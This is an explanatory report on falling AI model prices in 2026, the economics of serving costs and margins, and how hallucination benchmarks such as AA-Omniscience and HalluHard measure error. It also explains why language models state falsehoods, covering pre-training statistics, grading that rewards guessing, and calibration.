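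Denain puts that decline at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If the first AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model charges $50,000, the same job would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years. Part of the decline comes from shorter answers. For example, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

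Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which comes from slopes drawn through a handful of points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers. Ord's paper reproduces a version with relative numbers on the axis, but it still has only a few points. Denain's better argument is that the slope isn't fixed. One study of training methods found a method with more than twice the slope of a common alternative, though with much less computing than o1 used. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the company's costs.

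Denain cautions that models may have a minimum useful size and that distilled models are more brittle. Both caveats apply to the 5- to 10-fold decline. If there is a minimum size, the price of a demanding task would approach a floor that depends on how cheaply chips can run a model of that size. Because distilled models are more brittle, a customer who waits two years for the $500 version might get the same test score but more failures on unusual jobs.

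Most of the two arguments can be true together. Suppose the cost of the best performance rises g-fold a year and the cost of any level already reached falls r-fold a year. Someone whose budget just covers today's best model, and never grows, can afford after t years whatever was best at an earlier time s, where

g^s = r^(t − s), so s / t = ln r / (ln g + ln r)

With g between 3 and 18, and r between 5 and 10, that fraction lies between 0.36 and 0.68. The fixed budget buys steadily better models, as Denain expects, but they improve only about a third to two-thirds as fast as the frontier. After three years they would be one to two years behind, and the gap would keep growing. Ord also predicts that practical use will lag further and further behind the headline results.

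The length of the lag depends mostly on whether g stays high. In the regressions, cost had a small effect for mathematics and software, which suggests a shorter lag there than for GPQA Diamond. The more recent evidence comes from the prices companies charged in 2026.

### Price cuts and spending in 2026

During the summer, most of the cutting happened at the lower and middle tiers. PYMNTS collected the changes in input prices:

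| Model | Tier | Price before, per million input tokens | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's cheapest | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's middle | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's flagship | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google's middle | $1.50 | $0.75, until the end of 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic's middle | $2.00, due to rise to $3.00 | $2.00 |

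A single announcement widened the price gap between OpenAI's cheapest model and its flagship from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1. In the autumn the cuts reached stronger models. OpenAI halved its prices for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% the same month, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's best generally available model, kept its price of $10 for input and $50 for output, but Anthropic cut the charge for cached input, text that the model has already processed, by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Its successor, Fable 5.2, costs $8 for input and $40 for output. Moonshot, a Chinese company, sells its open-weight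 Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

At Anthropic, at least, the newest models have recently cost less to use than the ones they replaced. By the company's own figures, Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. This is evidence against a steady 3- to 18-fold annual rise in cost. However, the trend that Gundlach and colleagues measured concerns the most difficult problems a model can solve, where it may still write enormous numbers of tokens, rather than typical workloads.

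Customers have also moved to cheaper models. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, told Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, that companies now set defaults that steer employees away from frontier models. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported that two indexes of the average price paid per token had fallen by about half from their peaks by late October. An index from the data firm Silicon Data fell from $2.07 per million tokens to less than $1. Some of that decline comes from AI agents, which reread the same material many times during long tasks, so more of their tokens are cheap cached ones.

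Observers disagree about how much open-weight models matter here. Steve Hou of Silicon Data told Phillips that customers are routing work to them. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Kharazian found that only 6.4% of businesses that pay for AI use open-weight models, and credited cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic instead. Hou and Kharazian may be looking at different customers. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

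Ramp's index of the average token price fell 41% between March and early September. After a drop that large, customers have to use about 70% more tokens to spend the same amount. Token spending by businesses on Ramp grew 42% in July but only 1.5% across August and September, when token use rose only slightly more than enough to offset lower prices. Spending then grew 8.9% in the month to 23 October.

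Among the heaviest users, the top 1% of firms on Ramp, monthly AI spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Kharazian cautions that many engineers take August off and that late transactions can change these figures. Still, spending per employee rose at the median firm and among the top 10%, so the slowdown looks like thrift among the heaviest users rather than a general loss of interest.

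### Technical savings and thinner margins

Forecasts depend partly on how much of the 2026 price cuts came from lower profit margins and how much from models becoming cheaper to run, because a seller can give up its margin only once.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market debut shows one seller's costs unusually clearly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compared the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Revenue rose 14-fold, to $16.3 billion, while the cost of serving customers rose only about 2.3-fold, to $2.4 billion. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier, and 66 cents after also paying partner fees and marketing.

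Before the autumn cuts, Anthropic's prices were far above the cost of running its models. They could have fallen almost sevenfold before revenue failed to cover that cost, though such a cut would have left nothing for research. The margin may make the company look somewhat better than it should, because Anthropic could not get enough computing to meet demand, and the shortage held down its serving costs.

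Anthropic attributes the lower cost of using Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 to lower prices and better efficiency, "while preserving our margins". If the margin held, the cost of serving must have fallen in proportion to customers' bills. For Opus 5.5, the 20% price cut alone would have left customers paying 80% of the old bill, but they paid 60%. If the price cut applied equally to every kind of token, each task needed about a quarter less billable work (0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75).

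The Luna cut looks more like competition. OpenAI lowered the price of an existing model by 80%, and better serving software alone is unlikely to have cut costs fivefold that quickly. A seller with margins like Anthropic's could make the same cut with no engineering gain and still cover its serving costs. Google's half-price offer on Gemini Flash expires on 1 January, which suggests a promotion rather than a permanently lower cost.

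The cost of renting the specialised chips called GPUs rose during 2026 while token prices fell sharply. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, concludes that AI companies are increasingly selling below cost. Anthropic's accounts don't support this if only the cost of serving models is counted. They fit it better once research and training are included, because the company reported an operating margin of −3% in its latest quarter. Rising rents also make it less likely that cheaper hardware explains this year's fall in token prices. The remaining explanations are better methods, thinner margins and customers switching to cheaper models.

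### What a shortage of chips, power or credit would do

The price of a given GPQA Diamond score falls 5.3-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.43 to cheaper computing. If computing stopped getting cheaper, the price would still fall 3.7-fold a year, and 8.2-fold on the AIME problems. Computing would have to become nearly four times as expensive every year to cancel the trend on GPQA Diamond, or a little over three times if competition could not lower profit margins any further. A chip shortage would therefore probably slow the fall in the price of existing performance, but only an extreme shortage would reverse it.

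A computing shortage would hurt users of the newest models more, because those models' gains depend on extra computing. Doubling the cost of computing would roughly double the cost of serving a long reasoning task, and a seller with too few chips can raise prices or limit each customer's use. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity, and that the short-term capacity it buys to fill gaps usually costs more per unit.

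A long chip shortage could also slow the search for methods that make the performance of older models cheaper, because that research needs chips. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use.

Chips need electricity, so a delayed power connection has the same effect as a delayed chip. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had reached a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, but Reuters could not verify the report. Phillips expects AI to become more expensive to provide because of higher borrowing costs and growing opposition to data centre construction, an issue in the November 2026 US elections.

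The industry also depends on lenders and investors. Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.9 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, so it needs growth or outside money to pay for its computing and other expenses. The largest American cloud companies are on track for $800 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs. Smaller data-centre companies sold bonds to build before they had signed tenants, and Morgan Stanley has flagged up to $300 billion of those bonds as vulnerable if token prices don't keep up.

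If lenders cut back their funding, the price of today's level of performance might fall faster at first. Companies would still have their installed chips, and the owner of such chips gains from any customer who pays more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. Many of Anthropic's contracts also require minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Sellers that had been charging less than their serving costs would have to raise prices, but Anthropic's figures suggest that it isn't one of them.

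The later effects would be the opposite. With less money for new data centres and training runs, better models would arrive more slowly, and developers would have fewer strong new models to distil into cheap ones. Old chips would also wear out without enough replacements. Prices for 2026-level performance would probably still fall for a few years, but buyers who want something better could wait longer and pay more.

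## How factual accuracy is measured, and why published error rates differ

Published error rates, unlike prices per token, have no common unit. Between October 2025 and February 2026, testers reported rates below 1% and rates of 60% for well-known models. Most of the gap came from differences in the questions they asked and the totals they divided the mistakes by.

### How a factual test works

To test a model's knowledge, testers collect questions that each have one short, undisputed answer that won't change over time. They would ask "Who was prime minister of Japan in 1985?" rather than "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" The model answers each question, often without web access, and a grader compares the reply with an answer key. The grader is often another language model, because reading thousands of replies by hand for every new release would take too long.

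One such test is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dates from October 2026. It has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering, and models answer them without any tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Four measures come out of those grades:

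- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by all questions.
- The error rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all questions.
- The guess rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it answered partly or not at all.
- The net score is accuracy minus the error rate, on a scale from −100 to 100.

Artificial Analysis calls the guess rate the "hallucination rate", which many readers take to mean the error rate.

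Test builders prefer hard questions because a question that every model gets right doesn't help compare them. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed such questions from the original 6,000. The remaining questions are useful for comparing how much models know, but the error rates on them exaggerate how often an ordinary user will get a false answer, since most people's questions are easier.

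Answer keys and graders are also sometimes wrong. About 3% of the items in SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, are probably faulty. That hardly matters for a model that gets 40% of questions wrong, but on a test with similar flaws, most of a measured error rate of 2% might come from faults in the test. Scores also vary by chance. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 3,000 questions once, so for a model that gets about half of them right, the margin of error is nearly two percentage points either way, and a one-point lead in accuracy means very little.

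Artificial Analysis publishes some questions and keeps the rest private. When version 1.1 came out, the average net score of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions. If a later model does much better on the public questions, it was probably trained on them.

### Two models and four rankings

Suppose Model A gets 60% of questions right and has a guess rate of 59%, while Model B gets 45% right and has a guess rate of 4%. Model A gives false answers to 59% of the 40% of questions it doesn't get right, so 23.6% of all its replies are false. For Model B, the figure is 4% of 55%, or 2.2%.

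| Per 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 450 |
| Wrong | 236 | 22 |
| Abstained or partly answered | 164 | 528 |
| Net score | 36.4 | 42.8 |
| Share of right and wrong answers that are right | 72% | 95% |

Model A does better on accuracy, and Model B does better on the other three measures. Per 1,000 questions, Model A gives 150 more right answers than Model B and 214 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Under the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, in which a wrong answer loses L points, Model A scores 60 − 23.6L and Model B scores 45 − 2.2L. The scores are equal when L is 15 / 21.4, or about 0.7. The net score sets L at 1, so it favours Model B.

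Model A is the better choice when mistakes are easy to notice and do little harm. A programmer looking for possible causes of a bug can test each one, and loses only a minute on a wrong guess. Model B is better when nobody will check the answer before using it, as with a drug dose or a fact that goes straight into a database.

It's less obvious which model is better for someone who checks every answer. With Model A, they have 836 answers to check and 400 facts to look up, because 236 answers were wrong and 164 were missing or incomplete. With Model B, they have 472 answers to check and 550 facts to look up. If a check takes two minutes and a lookup takes five, both models leave about 61 hours of work. If checking is any quicker relative to looking things up, Model A saves more time, despite making more than ten times as many errors. This assumes that the checks catch every mistake, but tired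 people miss some.

### AA-Omniscience in autumn 2026

The main AA-Omniscience measures fit together, so any two of accuracy, guess rate and net score give the third. With accuracy a and guess rate h, the net score is a − h(1 − a), and therefore

a = (net score + h) / (1 + h)

Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a guess rate of 50%, so its accuracy is (0.48 + 0.50) / 1.50, or about 65%. In the table, "≈" marks figures calculated this way from rounded ones, so they may be off by about a point. All four rows are for version 1.1, at the effort setting (how much the model reasons before answering) that Artificial Analysis used for each model.

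| Model and effort | Accuracy | Guess rate | Error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 68% | ≈69% | ≈22% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | ≈65% | 50% | ≈17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | ≈59% | 11% | ≈5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | ≈48% at most | 4% | ≈2% to 4% | 46 at most |

Gemini 4 Argon's net score was outside the top three, so it was at most 46, which means its accuracy was at most about 48%. Among these four models, the ranking by accuracy is the reverse of the ranking by guess rate. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy is about 7 points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's, but its error rate is about 13 points higher, so Opus is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

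In November, Artificial Analysis reported a guess rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Even if Astra matched the best accuracy in the table, 68%, its error rate would be about 19%. If its accuracy were 60%, its results would match Model A's.

The rows use different effort settings, but that probably explains little of the gap between 50% and 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 was only one point more accurate at the highest setting than at the second-highest. On the older version of the test, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

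Changing the version matters more. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the easy questions were removed, so a model can look worse in November than in September when only the test has changed. Guess rate alone is also a poor basis for choosing a model. The lowest rate on the older leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can store far fewer facts than its large competitors.

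Press reports mix these measures up. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate in its headline, based on its net score of 54. Carbon does lead on net score, but Argon has a lower guess rate, at 4% against Carbon's 11%. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and defined that rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. That definition can't be right, because the two figures would add up to 142%. The rate applies only to the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, and 88% of 46% is about 40%, so the model got 54 right and about 40 wrong out of every 100. That fits the net score of 13 reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

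Developers also publish hallucination rates from their own tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it announced a rate of 4.2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). By 5:20 that afternoon, OpenAI had lowered that figure to 2% and the one for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said its fixes made the numbers its "best estimate of available model performance". The reported improvement over the older model went from about threefold to almost fivefold within hours, though customers would have noticed no change in either model. Such rates are useful for comparing models that one company tested in the same way on the same day, but they can't be compared with a guess rate from Artificial Analysis.

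Even a model with web access has to know roughly what a question is about before it can search for the right thing, so these tests still matter, though perhaps less. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asked how MCP, a protocol that connects models to other software, works with the database service Supabase. Models with more stored knowledge handled the question better.

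### Long answers with citations

Most people ask a chatbot for an explanation, read it and ask something else, rather than asking for thousands of unrelated facts. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in this kind of conversation. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. After the model's first answer, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

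An automatic grader then does the following:

1. It picks out individual factual claims, each with its citation.
2. It looks for the cited source on the web and fetches the full text, including PDFs.
3. It checks that the source exists and that the details of the citation are correct.
4. It checks that the source supports the claim.

A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test includes time-sensitive questions. The paper exists, so a reader who only glanced at the citation would find nothing wrong. The claim fails the second check because SimpleQA only accepts questions whose answers don't change.

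Programming answers rarely have citations, so the grader instead looks for software packages, functions or options that don't exist, and fails the whole answer if it finds one. The average across the four subjects therefore mixes a rate per claim with a rate per answer. A rate per claim understates how often answers contain a failure. If 30% of claims fail, an answer with five independent claims has an 83% chance of containing at least one failure.

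A true statement fails if it has the wrong citation, so a 60% failure rate doesn't mean that 60% of what the model wrote was untrue. This difference matters little to a lawyer who must cite the source, but a lot to someone who just wants to understand a topic.

To test the grader, two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims by hand. The grader agreed with them 97% of the time on whether the source was right and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Given this disagreement, a gap of two or three points between models means little, but grading errors can't account for a gap of 30 points.

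### What web search changed

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. The results for that model and for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on vary a lot by subject:

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
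| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped greatly on research and medical questions, where a model without it has to reconstruct the contents of a particular document from memory. It barely helped GPT-5.2 on legal questions, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming with search. Search halved hallucinations for one model on average, but that isn't a general rule.

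Search mostly stopped models from inventing sources. On the research questions, the share of claims with a bad citation fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

This improvement leaves users with errors that are harder to catch. They can expose a citation to a nonexistent paper in seconds, but finding that a real paper doesn't contain the claim takes careful reading. Fan and colleagues say one cause is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are hard to get in any other form. That part of the problem looks fixable with better tools. The researchers are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing.

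Search works far better for short questions than for long answers. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, close to the highest score possible given the test's faulty questions. Finding one date on a web page is much easier than writing several paragraphs in which every sentence has to match a source.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation. The error rate rose with each turn in the three subjects with citations but fell in programming, apparently because the questions narrowed from "build this" to "fix this function". A test with a single question per conversation would miss both the repeated mistakes and the changes in error rate.

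### What extra reasoning changed

Reasoning before answering usually lowered the error rate, but more reasoning didn't reliably lower it further. Averaged over the four subjects, switching reasoning on cut the rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's model did slightly worse with reasoning, at 76.8% compared with 75.8% without it.

Fan and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning on the legal questions:

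| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.2 got most of its gain from the first increase in reasoning effort, and it did worse at medium effort than at low. Opus 4.5's error rate barely changed. Models that reason for longer also write longer answers with more claims. The grader extracted 1,184 claims from Opus 4.5's answers at low effort and 1,454 at high effort. At the measured error rates, the number of failed claims rose from about 547 to about 651, so a reader of the longer answers would meet more errors even though the rate was slightly lower. For GPT-5.2, the extra reasoning did reduce errors, from about 588 failed claims without reasoning to about 380 at high effort.

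Reasoning's effect on abstention also depends on the model. In a separate set of 350 short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained more often with reasoning than without, while the DeepSeek models abstained less often. Some of the questions asked about artworks and papers that Fan and colleagues had made up, and others about real but obscure ones. Models often declined to answer questions about the invented items and did much worse on the obscure ones, perhaps because their training data included a little about the real items, which led them to guess. A test of invented items would therefore make the same models look more careful than a test of obscure facts.

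### Why 1% and 60% can both be true

The lowest published error rates come from tests in which the model summarises a document that the tester supplies. Vectara, which sells AI search software, keeps a leaderboard for this task. In October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7% on it, second to a specialised model at 0.6%, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a small, cheap model that was already old by then. Claude Opus 4.5, which was newer and much stronger, had a rate more than 80 times as high on HalluHard without search, so the difference between the tasks must matter more than the difference in ability.

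Summarising is easier than answering from memory because the facts are already in the supplied text. The model can also leave out whatever it doesn't understand, whereas in a recall test it is asked for a specific fact that the tester chose for being hard. Grading is easier too, since the grader only compares the summary with one document, but a summary that repeats a mistake in that document still passes. Fan and colleagues add that such tests partly measure whether a model sticks to the supplied text when told to.

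Models can also have low error rates without a supplied document. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about ordinary topics and checks each claim, the GPT-5 models can get down to about 1% without web access. On HalluHard, GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 64.8%. The results differ so much because many good web pages cover LongFact's topics, so the facts appeared many times in the models' training data, whereas HalluHard asks for the details of particular cases, guidelines and papers, with citations.

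| Test and model | What the model has to do | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's leaderboard, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Summarise a supplied document | Summaries with unsupported content | 0.7% |
| LongFact, GPT-5 family | Explain well-known topics from memory | False claims | about 1% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | Recall hard facts | Wrong answers, out of all questions | ≈17% |
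| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | Recall hard facts | Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 50% |
| HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 with search | Write cited answers over three turns | Claims or code answers that fail a check | 30.2% |
| HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, from memory | The same | 60.0% |

The two rows for Claude Opus 5.5 describe the same replies to the same questions.

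Some testers now report separate scores for different skills. The FACTS suite from Google DeepMind (2025) scores answers from memory, answers with web search, answers from a supplied document and answers about images. The company's own Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score of the 15 models tested, at 68.8%. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, its errors fell by 55% on the search questions but by 35% on the memory questions.

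The most relevant error rate for a particular job comes from the test that most resembles it. An office that wants summaries of short reports it pastes in can start from the low rates, though long or messy documents will probably raise them. A law firm's search for cases to support an argument is much closer to the tasks in HalluHard, and even with search switched on, its staff would have to open every source and read the cited passage.

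## Why models state falsehoods, and which causes can be removed

Language models rarely misspell words, but they invent birthdays, court cases and dissertation titles. They can learn spelling because its patterns recur millions of times in the training text, but they can't infer a birthday missing from that text because birthdays follow no pattern. Missing facts are only one cause of falsehoods, and a remedy for one cause may not fix another.

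### Facts the model has never seen

Kalai and colleagues proved that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, leads to falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof links writing to an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this imaginary test are true ones from the training text, and half are random errors. Any language model can take the test. It labels a statement valid if the probability it gives that statement is above 1 / |E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is:

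error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The fraction |V| / |E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's output that lands above the cutoff and the share of the training text that does. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a gap could predict text better just by scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down.

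A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones does badly on the test, so it must also write false birthdays. To estimate how often, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a tiny training text mentions ten birthdays: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three private people once each. Three of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so Turing's method gives a 30% chance that the next mention concerns somebody new. The model has no information about that person's birthday, and a random date is right once in 365 tries. If it still states dates as often as the training text does, about 30% of its birthday statements will be false.

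Facts that appear only once in the training text indicate how much is missing from it. A model may well remember a birthday it saw once, but a text in which many birthdays appear only once is also missing the birthdays of many other people.

Ten mentions are far too few for the formal result, which subtracts correction terms that shrink as the data grow. With 100 million birthday mentions, 20% of them one-offs, and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is

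20% − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N ≈ 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%

where N is the number of mentions. With only a million mentions, the guarantee drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues round the result to a simpler rule: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20% of them wrong. By the same rule it should almost never miss a country's capital, because every capital appears many times.

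Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. The theorem already covers text with many abstentions, and the model learns to abstain as often as people do, which has little to do with which facts its training text contains.

More data helps with any fixed list of facts, since a birthday that appears once in today's training text may appear five times in a larger one. But the larger text also includes new people who appear only once, so scale alone probably won't eliminate unfamiliar facts. Search can supply those that somebody has published.

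The theorem also sets only a minimum, and some falsehoods have other causes. Invented references, for example, have been a notorious kind of hallucination, even though most titles appear many times in the training text because authors publicise their books and papers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Letter counting is a similar case of a model poorly suited to its task, and developers have largely dealt with it. In OpenAI's 2025 paper, DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 every time, because it processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out first and gets the right answer, 1. Extra reasoning helps because the answer can be worked out from the question, which isn't true of a stranger's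 birthday.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how developers score models. On a right-or-wrong test, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining and sometimes scores better. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and the tenth gave only minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to choose versions that guess when uncertain.

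They propose stating the penalty L from their scoring rule in the question itself. If the model should answer only when it is more than t confident, L should be t / (1 − t). For t = 0.75, L is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

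(The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. The version from 2026 has 3.)

The penalty changes the verdict on o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, the two older models that OpenAI compared on SimpleQA, which were about equally accurate but gave wrong answers to 75% and 26% of the questions. Per 100 questions, they score as follows:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
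|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 |

The ranking of the two models reverses once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1/25 of a point. At a penalty of 1 or 3 points, a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat both, so even the more cautious model was far from a good policy for deciding when to answer.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether scoring could discourage developers from adopting a fix that works. They gave four models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1.

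| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the scoring rules, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. It costs more to run because the model has to answer twice and then judge the pair.

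Stating the scoring rule in the question helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 points per 100 questions. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even when the questions stated the rule, because they were too confident in answers they should have withheld. Better incentives can't fully correct this overconfidence unless training also improves the model's ability to judge when it is right.

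The argument from scoreboards also has a weakness. In autumn 2026 the guess rates of leading models ranged from 4% to 59%, though their developers all compete on much the same public benchmarks. The model with the 59% rate was one of OpenAI's own, more than a year after the paper came out. Developers evidently have a lot of freedom to decide how often a model guesses, whatever the leaderboards reward, so training can remove much of the guessing when a developer wants it to.

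Developers could instead change pre-training to penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction, but that would be riskier. Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, told IBM Think that nobody fully understands why ordinary next-token prediction works so well, so the change might make the model worse overall.

### Confidence that stops matching accuracy

A threshold of 75% is useful only if the model is right about three-quarters of the time when its confidence is 75%. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain.

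Pre-training tends to produce good calibration, because a model predicts text less well when its probabilities for the next word are wrong. Preference training, which comes later, instead rewards the answers that raters like best. OpenAI's paper reprints a comparison from the company's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence tracked its accuracy closely before preference training but not after it.

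This result comes from one 2023 model answering questions with four options, so it is weak evidence of how much calibration today's models lose from preference training. Preference training also reduces some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that the model learned from its training text.

"Calibrated" has a second meaning in this literature, which can make the argument look contradictory. In the theorem about pre-training, a calibrated model is one with a small δ, so its writing fits the statistics of the training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that never states falsehoods can be expected to be badly calibrated in this sense, because it abstains where the training text would have stated a date. Users have no reason to mind this, because they need the model's confidence in its own answers to be right. A tester can check that by setting several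 confidence thresholds and seeing whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises and keeps its errors below the limit each threshold sets.

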